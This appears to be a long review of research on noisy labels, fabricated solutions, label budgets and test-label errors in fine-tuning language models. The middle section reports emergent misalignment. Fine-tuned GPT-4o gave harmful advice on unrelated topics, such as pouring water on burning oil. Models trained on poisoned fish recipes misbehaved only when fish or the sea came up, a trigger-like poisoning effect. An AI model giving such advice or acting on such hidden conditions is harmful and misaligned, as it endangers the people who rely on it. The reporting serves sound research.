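| Written by Gemma 2, wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% fabricated, 75% with right answers | 18% |
| 50% fabricated | 14% |
| 75% fabricated | 12% |
| All fabricated | 8% |

A training set in which a quarter of the solutions were fabricated hurt accuracy about as much as one in which every solution had a naturally occurring wrong answer. Training on human solutions gave lower accuracy than training on Gemma 2's wrong ones, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the human solutions' unfamiliar style. When Gemma 2 paraphrased them, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Differences of one or two points are within sampling error, and each figure is the highest the model reached on the test set during training, so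 all are somewhat optimistic.

Misra and colleagues found much larger losses with OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters. They altered one equation in each of up to 6,913 correct solutions to school maths problems and carried the wrong value through to the final answer. The alterations imitated six kinds of mistake the model had made. Accuracy, the share of problems the model solved at least once in two tries, fell from 43.6% with no altered solutions to 13.8% when all were altered.

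The harm depended on the kind of error. Replacing a number with a random one did less damage than predictable mistakes such as multiplying instead of dividing, as the theory of random and systematic errors would suggest. Correct steps followed by a wrong final answer did the most damage, and wrong steps followed by a right answer did the least. The errors also carried through the rest of each solution. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models tolerated many isolated errors but were highly sensitive to errors that made every later step wrong.

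Misra and colleagues then removed almost all of this loss with reinforcement learning that rewarded right final answers, which brought accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption. When the model was first trained on eight three-line examples of wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, accuracy after reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% without the examples. The examples seem to have taught the model only the format, while the reinforcement learning taught it the maths. However, the reinforcement learning relied on a correct answer key for 7,473 problems, so accurate labels were still needed in the key, though not in the solutions.

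### Verified and unverified solutions

Most developers who train on worked solutions discard those that fail a check. To test whether this helps, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write 63,200 solutions to maths problems, and they trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) on 31,600 of them chosen in different ways. The model averaged 41.6 over eight tests when the solutions were chosen at random and 40.0 when a GPT model had verified them. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. The standard errors were 0.4 to 0.5 points, so verification may have lowered scores slightly and almost certainly did not raise them much. Results for code and science were similar, and they dropped the checking step.

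Choosing better questions helped far more than checking answers. The best source of code questions gave an average score of 38.8, compared with 21.6 for the worst. Keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or gave the longest answers to, also worked better than choosing questions at random.

Removing solutions with wrong answers may fail to improve accuracy because it also removes the hardest problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 solutions with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and the model trained on the correct solutions scored 43.3%. Filtering had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. But the full set was also more than twice as large, and the gap in scores is two problems out of 30.

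*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found the opposite when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and tested it for social bias. Training on reasoning that led to wrong answers gave significantly lower accuracy than training on correct reasoning, and training on a mix of the two fell in between. When a model misreads a short passage, its reasoning may contain little sound material to learn from, whereas a long maths solution can contain many good steps before its first mistake.

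### Wrong answers that cost a great deal

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in their four domains. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. A language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 questions per domain on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous". The table shows the percentage of answers graded poor or dangerous when the wrong training examples were obviously wrong.

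| Wrong examples in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

These figures do not support the paper's main claim. The abstract warns that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the domain, and the conclusion repeats the warning and extends it to safety. But the results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant, and the table supports this. With 100 questions, zero bad answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the test could have missed small harms, but not dramatic ones.

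The paper's other threshold, at least 50% correct data for reliable performance, is too low when the errors are obvious. With 50% correct data, 8% to 10% of answers about finance, health and law were bad, compared with none from the original model. When the errors were subtle, none of the answers in these domains were bad at 50%, although a language model judge may also be worse at spotting subtle mistakes.

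Fine-tuning reduced the share of excellent answers. GPT-4o's finance answers were excellent 89% of the time before fine-tuning and 16% after training on data that was 90% correct. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this drop to the wrong examples, but the share was about the same, 17%, when half of the data was wrong. The drop probably came from the fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the new examples were plainer than GPT-4o's usual answers. The study did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct examples, which would have settled the question. Its charts use the original GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data.

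To test safety, Ouyang and colleagues asked the models questions unrelated to their training topic. When 90% of the training examples were obviously wrong, 22.5% of the finance model's answers and 29.7% of the law model's were harmful. The finance model, for example, recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. With subtly wrong advice, the figures were 38.9% and 46.5%. All four rates fell to zero once half of the examples were correct, and the code models gave no harmful answers at any level. The safety results for health can't be used because they are identical to those for finance in every cell, which suggests a copying error.

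Researchers call this spread from a narrow topic to general behaviour emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Training on wrong advice in any of eight areas, such as car maintenance or law, led the model to give malicious or illegal suggestions on other subjects, while training on correct advice did not. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of code examples were insecure. Both thresholds are lower than Ouyang and colleagues' results would suggest.

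The test method may explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word. A model that would otherwise give a harmful answer one time in twenty may then never give one. The same setting may have exaggerated the jump in bad answers between 50% and 90% wrong data, because the most probable answer can switch from right to wrong once most examples are wrong.

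Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with toxic characters in fiction and other texts. It grew stronger when only 5% of the examples were wrong, before any harmful answers appeared. Training the misaligned code model on just 120 examples of secure code lowered its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

### Why the costs differ so much

A model can learn from flawed demonstrations of a skill it already has, but it has to learn a new skill from the examples themselves. Chandra and colleagues' hardest task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Without fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt, their models solved almost none of the puzzles. Fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy to 36%, while fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers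 raised it only to 16%. On the school maths problems, where the model already had some ability, wrong-answer solutions worked as well as correct ones.

Prior skill is not enough protection, however. GPT-4o answered nearly all of the finance, health and law questions correctly before Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned it, but gave mostly bad answers afterwards. Its training examples were consistent, unlike the failed maths solutions, which came from a model attempting to answer correctly and contained different errors each time. The wrong advice in Wang and colleagues' study came from a model instructed to give wrong advice, so all of it shared one habit that another model could learn.

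Consistent factual errors in training data also affect tasks that depend on those facts. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained eight models on false information, including wrong capital cities, and tested them on a game that required the true facts. All eight did worse than models trained on clean data, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In one small model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where using the false capital would change the answer, and rose slightly on the others. Averaging over both kinds of question would have understated the damage.

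Results also depend on what the researchers measure. Most of the maths experiments count only right final answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained models on wrong reasoning paired with right answers. These models' final answers were at least as good as those of models trained on correct reasoning, but their intermediate steps were worse. That difference matters to a student or an auditor who relies on the steps, but not to a user who reads only the answer.

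Safety tests that use only general questions can miss harm in the same way. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes. Between 10% and 30% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at any of these proportions, but they gave some when questions mentioned fish or the sea, and more often as the share of poisonous recipes rose.

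## Better labels or more labels for the same money

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels, buy a few good ones, or pay several people to label the same item. The (1 − 2η)² rule, where η is the error rate, gives a quick comparison for random errors in a two-class task. A label that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.64 correct labels, so it is the better buy if it costs less than 64% as much as a correct one. At 80% accuracy the limit is 36%, and at 70% it is 16%.

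These prices have to include the cost of obtaining each item as well as labelling it. A customer's message costs a bank almost nothing, because the bank already has it. A medical scan or a recorded interview can cost far more to obtain than to label.

### One label per item or three

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently. One label on each of three items is worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 clean examples. If three annotators label a single item instead, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

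0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Taking the majority vote of three labels cuts the noise rate from 20% to 10.4%, so the item is worth (1 − 0.208)² = 0.63 clean examples. The same three labels are worth more spread over three items, if the extra items cost nothing.

If an item costs *c* times as much as a label, the price of one label buys 0.36 / (*c* + 1) clean examples with one label per item and 0.63 / (*c* + 3) with three. The two are equal when *c* is about 1.7, and above that, three labels per item give more clean examples for the same money.

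| Accuracy of each annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | Value of an item with one label | Value of an item with three | Item price, in labels, above which three win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 9.0 |

By this rule, collecting three labels per item is never better than collecting one when unlabelled items are free, however inaccurate the annotators are. The break-even price of an item falls towards 0.6 times the price of a label as annotator accuracy falls towards 50%, but never goes below that.

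A developer can get the same majority label for less money by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. When each annotator is 80% accurate, the first two disagree on 32% of items, so the average item needs 2.32 labels instead of 3. This lowers the break-even price from 1.7 labels to about 0.8.

The calculation assumes two classes, independent random errors and a model that averages those errors out. When there are many classes and wrong answers are spread among them, a single label is worth more, and the break-even price at 80% accuracy rises to about 4.8 labels.

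Shared errors also weaken the case for repeated labels. If half of the errors fall on one recognisable kind of item that every annotator misreads, and the rest are independent slips, the majority label is right on 86.9% of items instead of 89.6%. The model learns the misreading whether the developer pays for repeated labels or more items. On the other items the annotators are already 89% accurate, so voting has fewer errors to correct, and three labels per item are the better choice only if an item costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a label. If annotators share all their errors, a second label on an item doesn't improve accuracy, and the money would be better spent on clearer guidelines or a different annotator.

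### What experiments with repeated labels found

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared labelling each item several times with labelling more items once, using 12 ordinary data-mining datasets. They trained decision trees on labels from simulated annotators, who gave the true label with a fixed probability. When annotators were right 60% of the time, an item cost three times as much as a label, and each item got five labels, repeated labelling beat single labelling on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This is consistent with the (1 − 2η)² rule, under which five votes per item give about 1.7 times as much value for money as one at those prices.

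The rule does not explain another of their results. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and 60% accurate annotators, adding labels to old items worked better than labeling new ones, even though new items were free. With 50 examples and 80% accurate annotators, labeling new items worked better. The first result is probably due to the use of decision trees, which readily fit individual wrong labels, while the rule assumes a learner that averages them out.

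Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, used a learner that copes better with noise and favored collecting one label per item. Their method trains a neural network on the raw labels and compares each worker's labels with the network's predictions. A worker who often contradicts the network is probably unreliable, so the method retrains the network with less weight on that worker's labels. This works with one label per item, as long as each worker labels enough items.

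They also proved an upper limit on the trained model's error, which is lowest with one label per item if workers are at least 82.5% accurate. The simple rule has no such threshold because it gives noisy labels more weight, whereas the limit in effect values a label at (1 − 2η)⁴ of a clean one. Actual error can be below the limit, so the best choice need not change at 82.5%, and in their experiments single labels stayed best at much lower accuracies.

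One of those experiments simulated 1.2 million labels for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. One label on each of 1.2 million images gave a better model than nine labels on each of about 133,000. Another used the real crowd labels behind MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. With a total of 35,000 labels, one label per image was again best. When Khetan and colleagues used all nine labels on every image, F1 was 43.3 with a majority vote and 45.1 with their method, compared with 51.2 when they trained on the dataset's final labels. Nine labels per image therefore still left a good part of the labeling error, which suggests that workers tended to miss the same objects.

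Even within this study, which choice was better depended on the method. In a test on small images with simulated workers, a conventional way of merging labels did better with five labels per image than with one, while the new method did best with one. Fine-tuned language models are probably closer to the second case, because pretraining helps them learn the shared pattern before they fit individual errors. REALM also works with a single label per item. Even when Ghiasvand and colleagues trained it for ten times as long as usual, its reliability estimate for nearly random annotators stayed at zero.

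Two other studies found that relabelling becomes more valuable as labels get noisier. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, tested this by inserting errors into a set of handwritten digits. *ActiveLab* (2023), starting from 500 labelled examples and a pool of 1,500 unlabelled ones, found relabelling vital once more than about 20% of labels were wrong. Neither result comes from fine-tuning a language model on text, so the 20% figure may be too low for that use.

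A developer who does relabel should choose which items to relabel. Sheng and colleagues compared four ways of spending extra labels, again with annotators who were 60% accurate. Giving every item the same number of labels produced an average accuracy of 73.7%. Choosing the items whose existing labels left the most doubt about the correct label raised it to 76.4%, choosing those on which the model was unsure raised it to 78.8%, and combining the two signals gave 79.5%. Picking the items with the most mixed labels worked badly because it spent most of the money on a few items and never returned to those whose first labels all agreed but were wrong.

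*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes sending suspect items back to the same expert and argues that this is equivalent to asking several annotators. This holds for accidental mistakes, and people do change their minds when they review their own labels, but an expert who has misunderstood the guidelines will misunderstand them again.

A developer who has several labels per item must still decide whether to merge them. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that, for two-class tasks, training on all the separate labels is more accurate than training on the majority label if the model suits the data. If it does not, majority labels are the safer option, though the model learns more slowly from them. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, keeping every label helped when annotators were 60% accurate and made no difference at 80%.

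Breadth also helps when training search models. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the total number of relevant passages fixed and varied how many belonged to each query. Using more queries with fewer labelled passages each improved the top-ranked results.

### Mixing cheap and good labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the choice between many cheap labels and a few good ones. They assumed prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, which came from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on binary common-sense questions, first with the weak labels and then with the correct ones, and tried different splits of each budget. The table shows the best split for each budget and its accuracy, averaged over three datasets. For the last column,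 they also included two worked examples in the prompt during training and testing.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

The shares are percentages of labels, not of money. With a $257 budget, a 90% share means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money about evenly. With a $1,025 budget, a 30% share means about 420 weak labels, which take only 4% of the money.

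Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. On a small budget, a developer cannot buy enough labels of either kind to teach the model the task fully, and weak labels improve the model more per dollar. On a medium budget, the developer can buy enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly all it can from them, but not enough correct labels to rely on those alone. It is then worth buying many weak labels and spending the rest of the budget on correct ones. On a large budget, correct labels alone are enough, and weak ones only add errors.

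Random errors would not produce this pattern. In a related test the weak labels were 70.2% accurate, so if their errors were random, ten of them would be worth 1.6 correct ones by the (1 − 2η)² rule. At a tenth of the price, weak labels would be the better buy on every budget. In the experiment they were the better buy only on budgets below around $1,000, probably because the small model's mistakes were systematic and the large model learned them.

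The design favors weak labels because the budgets leave out the cost of teaching the small Qwen model each task. It learned from 8,000 correct labels per task, which would cost $8,000 at the same prices. The model stands in for a cheap annotator who already knows the task, such as a non-specialist. The accuracies are also slightly optimistic, since each comes from the split that turned out best, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. Differences of two or three points are within the variation between runs.

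Larger models needed fewer labels. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which weak labels helped it. They caution that OpenAI may have prepared the model for questions of this kind. Still, the trend fits the idea that fine-tuning draws out a skill the model already has. When the model has the skill, a handful of correct examples is enough, and there is no reason to buy thousands of weak ones.

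Better weak labels, supplied by a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, did well by themselves, and mixing in correct labels mattered less. Since 2024, the models being fine-tuned have continued to get larger, and the models doing the labelling have become much better.

### What labels cost

With labels from language models, the price gap is now far larger than the tenfold gap in that experiment. Kurniawan and colleagues paid less than $0.70 to test three candidate models on 1,000 tweets and have the best one label 11,451 more. They got about 14,500 labels at under 0.005 cents each. Longer texts would cost proportionally more to label.

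The price of a human label is mostly the annotator's wage multiplied by the time the item takes. If a crowdworker earns $15 an hour and spends 15 seconds on a tweet, the label costs about 6 cents before any platform fee. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs two minutes, it costs $3.33. On these assumptions, the crowdworker's label costs more than 1,000 times as much as the language model's, and the specialist's more than 60,000 times as much. Real wages and times vary widely, but the gaps are so large that the exact figures hardly matter for the comparison.

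If a language model's errors were random, human labels would not be worth buying at such prices. Llama 3.3 was about 90% accurate on the cybersecurity tweets, so by the rule its 11,451 labels were equivalent to about 7,300 correct ones. Yet models trained on the 1,497 human labels performed better, probably because Llama's errors followed a pattern.

Combining labels from several language models may help, to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation*, reduced the cost by choosing a few models for each item instead of using all of them. On exam questions and film reviews, the smaller vote was about as accurate as the full vote or better. The saving matters most with expensive models or very large datasets, since at Llama's price labeling a tweet ten times costs a small fraction of a cent.

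*Self-Train, Then Buy* (November 2026) combines purchased human labels with nearly free model-generated ones to adapt hate-speech classifiers to datasets other than the one they were trained on. With 200 human labels alone, the average AUC was 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding labels on which Llama 3 was confident raised it to 0.865. Instead adding labels from a BERT model, kept only where they matched Llama's, raised it to 0.807. The gap between the two methods shrank from 0.058 with 200 human labels to 0.013 with 2,000, so the quality of the model-generated labels mattered less when there were more human labels.

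This looks like Mallen and Belrose's middling budget, but with real human labels instead of simulated ones. However, Llama 3 dates from 2024, and human annotators might have less to correct with a current model. On the German TikTok comments, models trained on GPT-5.2's labels already did as well as models trained on single crowdworkers' labels. When cheap labels work that well, money for human annotation is better spent on careful experts or on the test set.

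### When a few good examples beat many poor ones

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on pairs of sentences in two languages. They scored its translations with COMET, an automatic metric that runs from 0 to 100. After training on only 32 pairs, spread over ten language combinations, the model translated as well as or better than three general-purpose chat models of similar size. Increasing the training set from 32 to 1,024 pairs added about 2 points on average, and using all 74,623 pairs added another 0.5.

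They then replaced one side of each pair with a machine translation, made either sentence by sentence or word by word. Poor text lowered scores sharply when it was on the output side, which the model learns to write, but did much less harm on the input side and sometimes helped. After training on word-by-word German, the model translated other languages word by word too. For a German sentence that means "I find that really annoying", it wrote "The find I honestly said very annoying".

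Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (2025), reports that training on 32 good translation pairs gave a better translator than training on 1,024 pairs of medium quality. This is more likely because the medium pairs consistently taught a bad style than because each was less than 1/32 as useful as a good pair. Llama 2 could already translate and needed only examples of the desired output, which is similar to the argument that 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to train a chat model. It learned from the errors in the medium pairs just as efficiently. The errors did less damage in Hausa, which Llama 2 barely knew and so could not imitate as closely.

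The thesis also compares small sets of correct labels with large sets labelled by simple rules, using RoBERTa on eight datasets for classifying text and finding names in it. With ten correct examples per class, training directly on them beat one of the best methods for noisy labels on three of four classification tasks, even though that method also had thousands of rule-labelled examples and used the correct ones to check its progress. Finding names took more correct examples, from 50 sentences on one dataset to 400 on another, but 400 was still just 0.3% of the number of sentences labelled by rules.

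Training on the rule-based labels first and then on the correct ones, as Mallen and Belrose did, helped when correct labels were very scarce. But with 50 correct examples per class, or 500 sentences for name recognition, the rule-based labels added less than one point on six of the eight datasets. The correct examples helped most when about half of them contradicted the rule-based label. If more than 70% agreed with it, performance fell substantially. A developer who can afford only a few expert labels should therefore use many of them on items that the cheap annotator probably got wrong.

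Fokam and Beukman (2022), in *The Impact of Data Corruption on Named Entity Recognition for Low-resourced Languages*, ran a cleaner comparison between complete and incomplete labels. They trained four language models to find names in ten African languages and English. Keeping 10% of the sentences, with every name marked, preserved about 75% of the F1 from the full dataset. Keeping all the sentences but only 10% of the name labels preserved just above 10% of that F1. Changing labels to the wrong type of name gave slightly worse results.

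Both versions contained about the same number of name labels, but the sparse one would have cost more, because an annotator has to read every sentence. The result applies to omissions, not to errors in general. When nine in ten names are labeled as ordinary words, a model that fits the data learns to mark almost none. Even the crowdworkers who missed many opinions in the restaurant reviews missed far fewer than nine in ten, so a realistic rate of omission would reduce accuracy much less.

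Training on more pairs can also give worse results. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 translated best after training on 10,000 sentence pairs, scoring 43.6 on BLEU, another automatic measure. The score fell to 42.5 with 100,000 pairs and 40.0 with 10 million. The larger sets may have contained rougher translations, but the experiment did not separate the effect of quality from that of size.

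More data helps when the model lacks the skill. For Icelandic and Hausa, 1,024 translation pairs improved Llama 2 only modestly, and its translations often lost the original meaning. *Quality or Quantity?* (2024) studies Indigenous languages of the Americas and low-resource languages of India. Models improved consistently when they trained on translated text before fine-tuning, and they kept improving as the share of translated text in that earlier training grew.

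How many labels are worth buying also depends on the task. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on texts in 28 languages. For news topics, it recommends 400 to 800 labels per language, enough for such a classifier to reach 90% to 95% of its eventual score. When a language had only 25 to 100 labels, adding news data from other African languages helped as much as having several times as many labels, but it lowered accuracy once the language had a few hundred of its own. For sentiment in social media posts, the paper recommends planning for thousands of labels and switching to a pretrained model.

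## How to test whether better labels make a better model

The rates in the earlier sections come from other people's tasks, models and annotators, so a developer who wants the figure for their own task has to run an experiment. It should start with the test set, because errors in its labels distort every score.

### How errors in the test labels shrink a gain

As with random errors in training labels, a wrong answer matches a wrong label when there are only two classes. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, a share *t* of the test labels are right, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

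measured accuracy = a·t + (1 − a)(1 − t)

Each extra point of true accuracy therefore adds only 2t − 1 points to the measured accuracy. The table shows how a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 93% changes the measured accuracy on test sets of different quality.

| Test labels that are right | Score of the 90% model | Score of the 93% model | Measured gain | Test items needed, compared with perfect labels |
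|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0 | 93.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 86.0 | 88.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 82.0 | 84.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 74.0 | 75.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 times |

The last column is 1/(2t − 1)², the same formula as for noisy training labels. With many classes, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong test label. A gain then shrinks less because it is multiplied by a factor closer to *t*.

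Independent errors in the test labels lower the scores much more than the gain, so they are a bigger problem for measuring one model's accuracy than for choosing between two models. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived how many imperfect test labels give as much information about a model's error rate as one perfect label, and found the number surprisingly low at realistic error rates. When 95% of the labels are right, the formula above gives about 1.7 for a 90% accurate model and about 7 for a 99% accurate model, because in the second case the label errors outnumber the model's own errors by five to one.

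### When the model and the test share errors

Independence is least likely when one group labels both the training data and the test data. The model learns the systematic part of the group's errors, and on the test it earns points for repeating them. For two classes, the general rule is

measured error = e + n − 2c

where *e* is the model's true error rate, *n* the share of wrong test labels, and *c* the share of items on which both are wrong.

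Suppose a group of annotators misreads one kind of message, which makes up 5% of the data, and labels everything else correctly. A model trained on their labels gets those messages wrong, plus another 5% of the data, so its true accuracy is 90%. New guidelines then correct the misreading, and a model trained on the new labels is 93% accurate. Only one of its seven points of error falls on the messages that the original annotators misread. If the original annotators labelled the test set, the first model scores 95% and the second 90%, so the test shows a five-point drop even though true accuracy rose by three points.

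Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, note that good spam filters misclassified fewer than 1% of emails, while people sorting the same kind of email erred on 3% to 7%. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors fall on mislabeled emails. For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, the range is 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can appear more accurate. They advised training on labels as they naturally occur, errors included, and measuring on more accurate ones.

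Using the same labelling procedure for training and test data does not always inflate a score. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, researchers scored every model on test labels from each of five labelling set-ups. Models did no better on test labels from their own set-up than on the others, and the source of the test labels affected scores more than the source of the training labels did. The researchers had randomly assigned 917 annotators to the set-ups, about 180 to each, so no small group's habits could dominate a label set. When the same three people label both the training and test data, their habits can dominate both sets.

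Training and test labels can also share the judgments of a language model. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels, for wrong choices and had Gemini 3.1 Pro decide the suspect cases in both the training and the test data. Repairing the training labels raised the accuracy of a Qwen model by 0.51 points on the original test labels and by 0.59 points on the repaired ones. The two gains are close because the repairs affected only 191 of 8,552 test pairs. Both gains are small. If the models trained on the original and repaired labels disagreed on a tenth of the test pairs, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference in accuracy by about 0.3 points, and random variation from a single training run would add to that.

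Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, checked directly for shared errors using a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers, which suggests that it had learned from those labels. A developer can check for shared errors on a small scale by having experts correct a sample of test labels and counting how often each trained model gives the old, wrong answer. Public test sets need this check too because, as Land points out, benchmark makers rarely revisit their labels, and later benchmarks copy them, including the errors.

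### Whose judgement the test labels record

Two careful groups of annotators can produce different test labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied 10,461 comparisons between the replies of six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both sets of labels still ranked the six models in the same order.

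Jha explains that this is weak reassurance, because reversals cancel out in an average only to the extent that they do not favour particular models. The shift in a model's win rate from switching between the two groups' labels had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the shift in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6. Two models next to each other in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of changing places. At least one model changed rank in 28% of Jha's resamples of the comparisons. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one changing rank would be 86%.

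An experiment on label quality resembles the crowded ranking because it compares models that are a point or two apart. Two copies of one model, fine-tuned on different labels for the same texts, give mostly the same answers, so changing the test annotators would probably shift the gap between them by less than 2.6 points. But the shift could still be as large as the gain being measured. A language model isn't a neutral judge either. The three that Jha tried all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

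Studies of benchmarks support the same conclusion. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample of difficult photographs. The ranking of the models changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the old and new orders. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) found that correcting two well-known image benchmarks did not change the model rankings, but that the order of some models would reverse if label errors were more common. In *BenchMarker* (2026), removing badly written multiple-choice questions moved some of the ten language models up or down the ranking by as many as two places, more than removing random questions did.

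To compare two models, experts need to relabel only the test items on which the models disagree. When both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the gap between their scores. Cormack and Kołcz had an adjudicator review only the disagreements when they compared spam filters. If two models disagree on 10% of 2,000 test items, experts have 200 to review. They should not see the existing label or know which model gave which answer. This is safer than having experts review only the labels that a language model rejects, as Nahum and colleagues did, because that favours models whose answers resemble the language model's. Each additional model adds disagreements, so the method saves less work when more models are compared.

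### Five designs

Researchers have tried five main ways of linking label quality to model accuracy.

| Design | What it can show | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert errors at set rates | The cost of a known number and kind of errors | Inserted errors differ from annotators' errors |
| Label the same items under different procedures | Whether a procedure trains a better model | With one group per procedure, the procedure and the people |
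| Correct a random part of the labels | What removing real errors is worth | The correctors' own habits, above all if they also label the test |
| Cross label quality with the amount of data | Whether more data can replace better labels | Larger sets also get more training |
| Correlate agreement and accuracy across existing datasets | Very little about causes | Task difficulty, test-label errors and everything else that differs |

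Inserting errors costs almost nothing beyond computing time. The developer controls the noise rate and can repeat the experiment with many random draws, since any one draw may spoil unusually useful examples. This design is suited to studying how a model responds to noise, but it is a poor way to predict the effect of a particular annotation team's errors. Khan and Misri say that neither of their two kinds of inserted error imitates the way human errors depend on the item. A developer can make the inserted errors more realistic by having experts check a few hundred real labels, counting how often each right label was replaced by each wrong one, and inserting errors in those proportions. *NoiseBench* did something similar, and the real errors still behaved differently from the inserted ones.

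Developers have to choose between labelling procedures, so a useful test labels the same items under each one. Randomly assigning annotators to procedures makes the comparison fair, as in *Annotation Sensitivity*. Random assignment is impossible when comparing kinds of people, as Donhauser and colleagues did with students and crowdworkers, but each kind still needs more than one group of annotators. Procedures also affect the balance of classes in the training data, not only accuracy. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, rearranging the questions without changing the definitions raised the share of offensive-language labels from 51.6% to 59.0%.

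Developers can test the effect of real labeling errors by correcting randomly chosen parts of an existing dataset and training a model at each stage. If 10% of the labels are wrong, having experts relabel a random quarter of the items lowers the error rate to about 7.5%, a random half to 5%, and the whole set to nearly zero. The selection has to be random. When researchers correct only the items that a program flags, as Song and colleagues did, the result depends on which errors the program can find and gives little information about those it missed. Different experts should label the test set, because otherwise a model trained on the corrected labels will score higher for learning the correctors' habits.

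To vary both label quality and quantity, a team can buy cheap and careful labels for training sets of, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 texts. If careful labels raise accuracy by four points with 500 texts but only one point with 2,000, more data can largely replace them. If the gap stays at four points, the cheap labels probably contain systematic errors that more data cannot remove. This design separates the two cases more directly than any other, and it shows how many careful labels match a given number of cheap ones without a formula.

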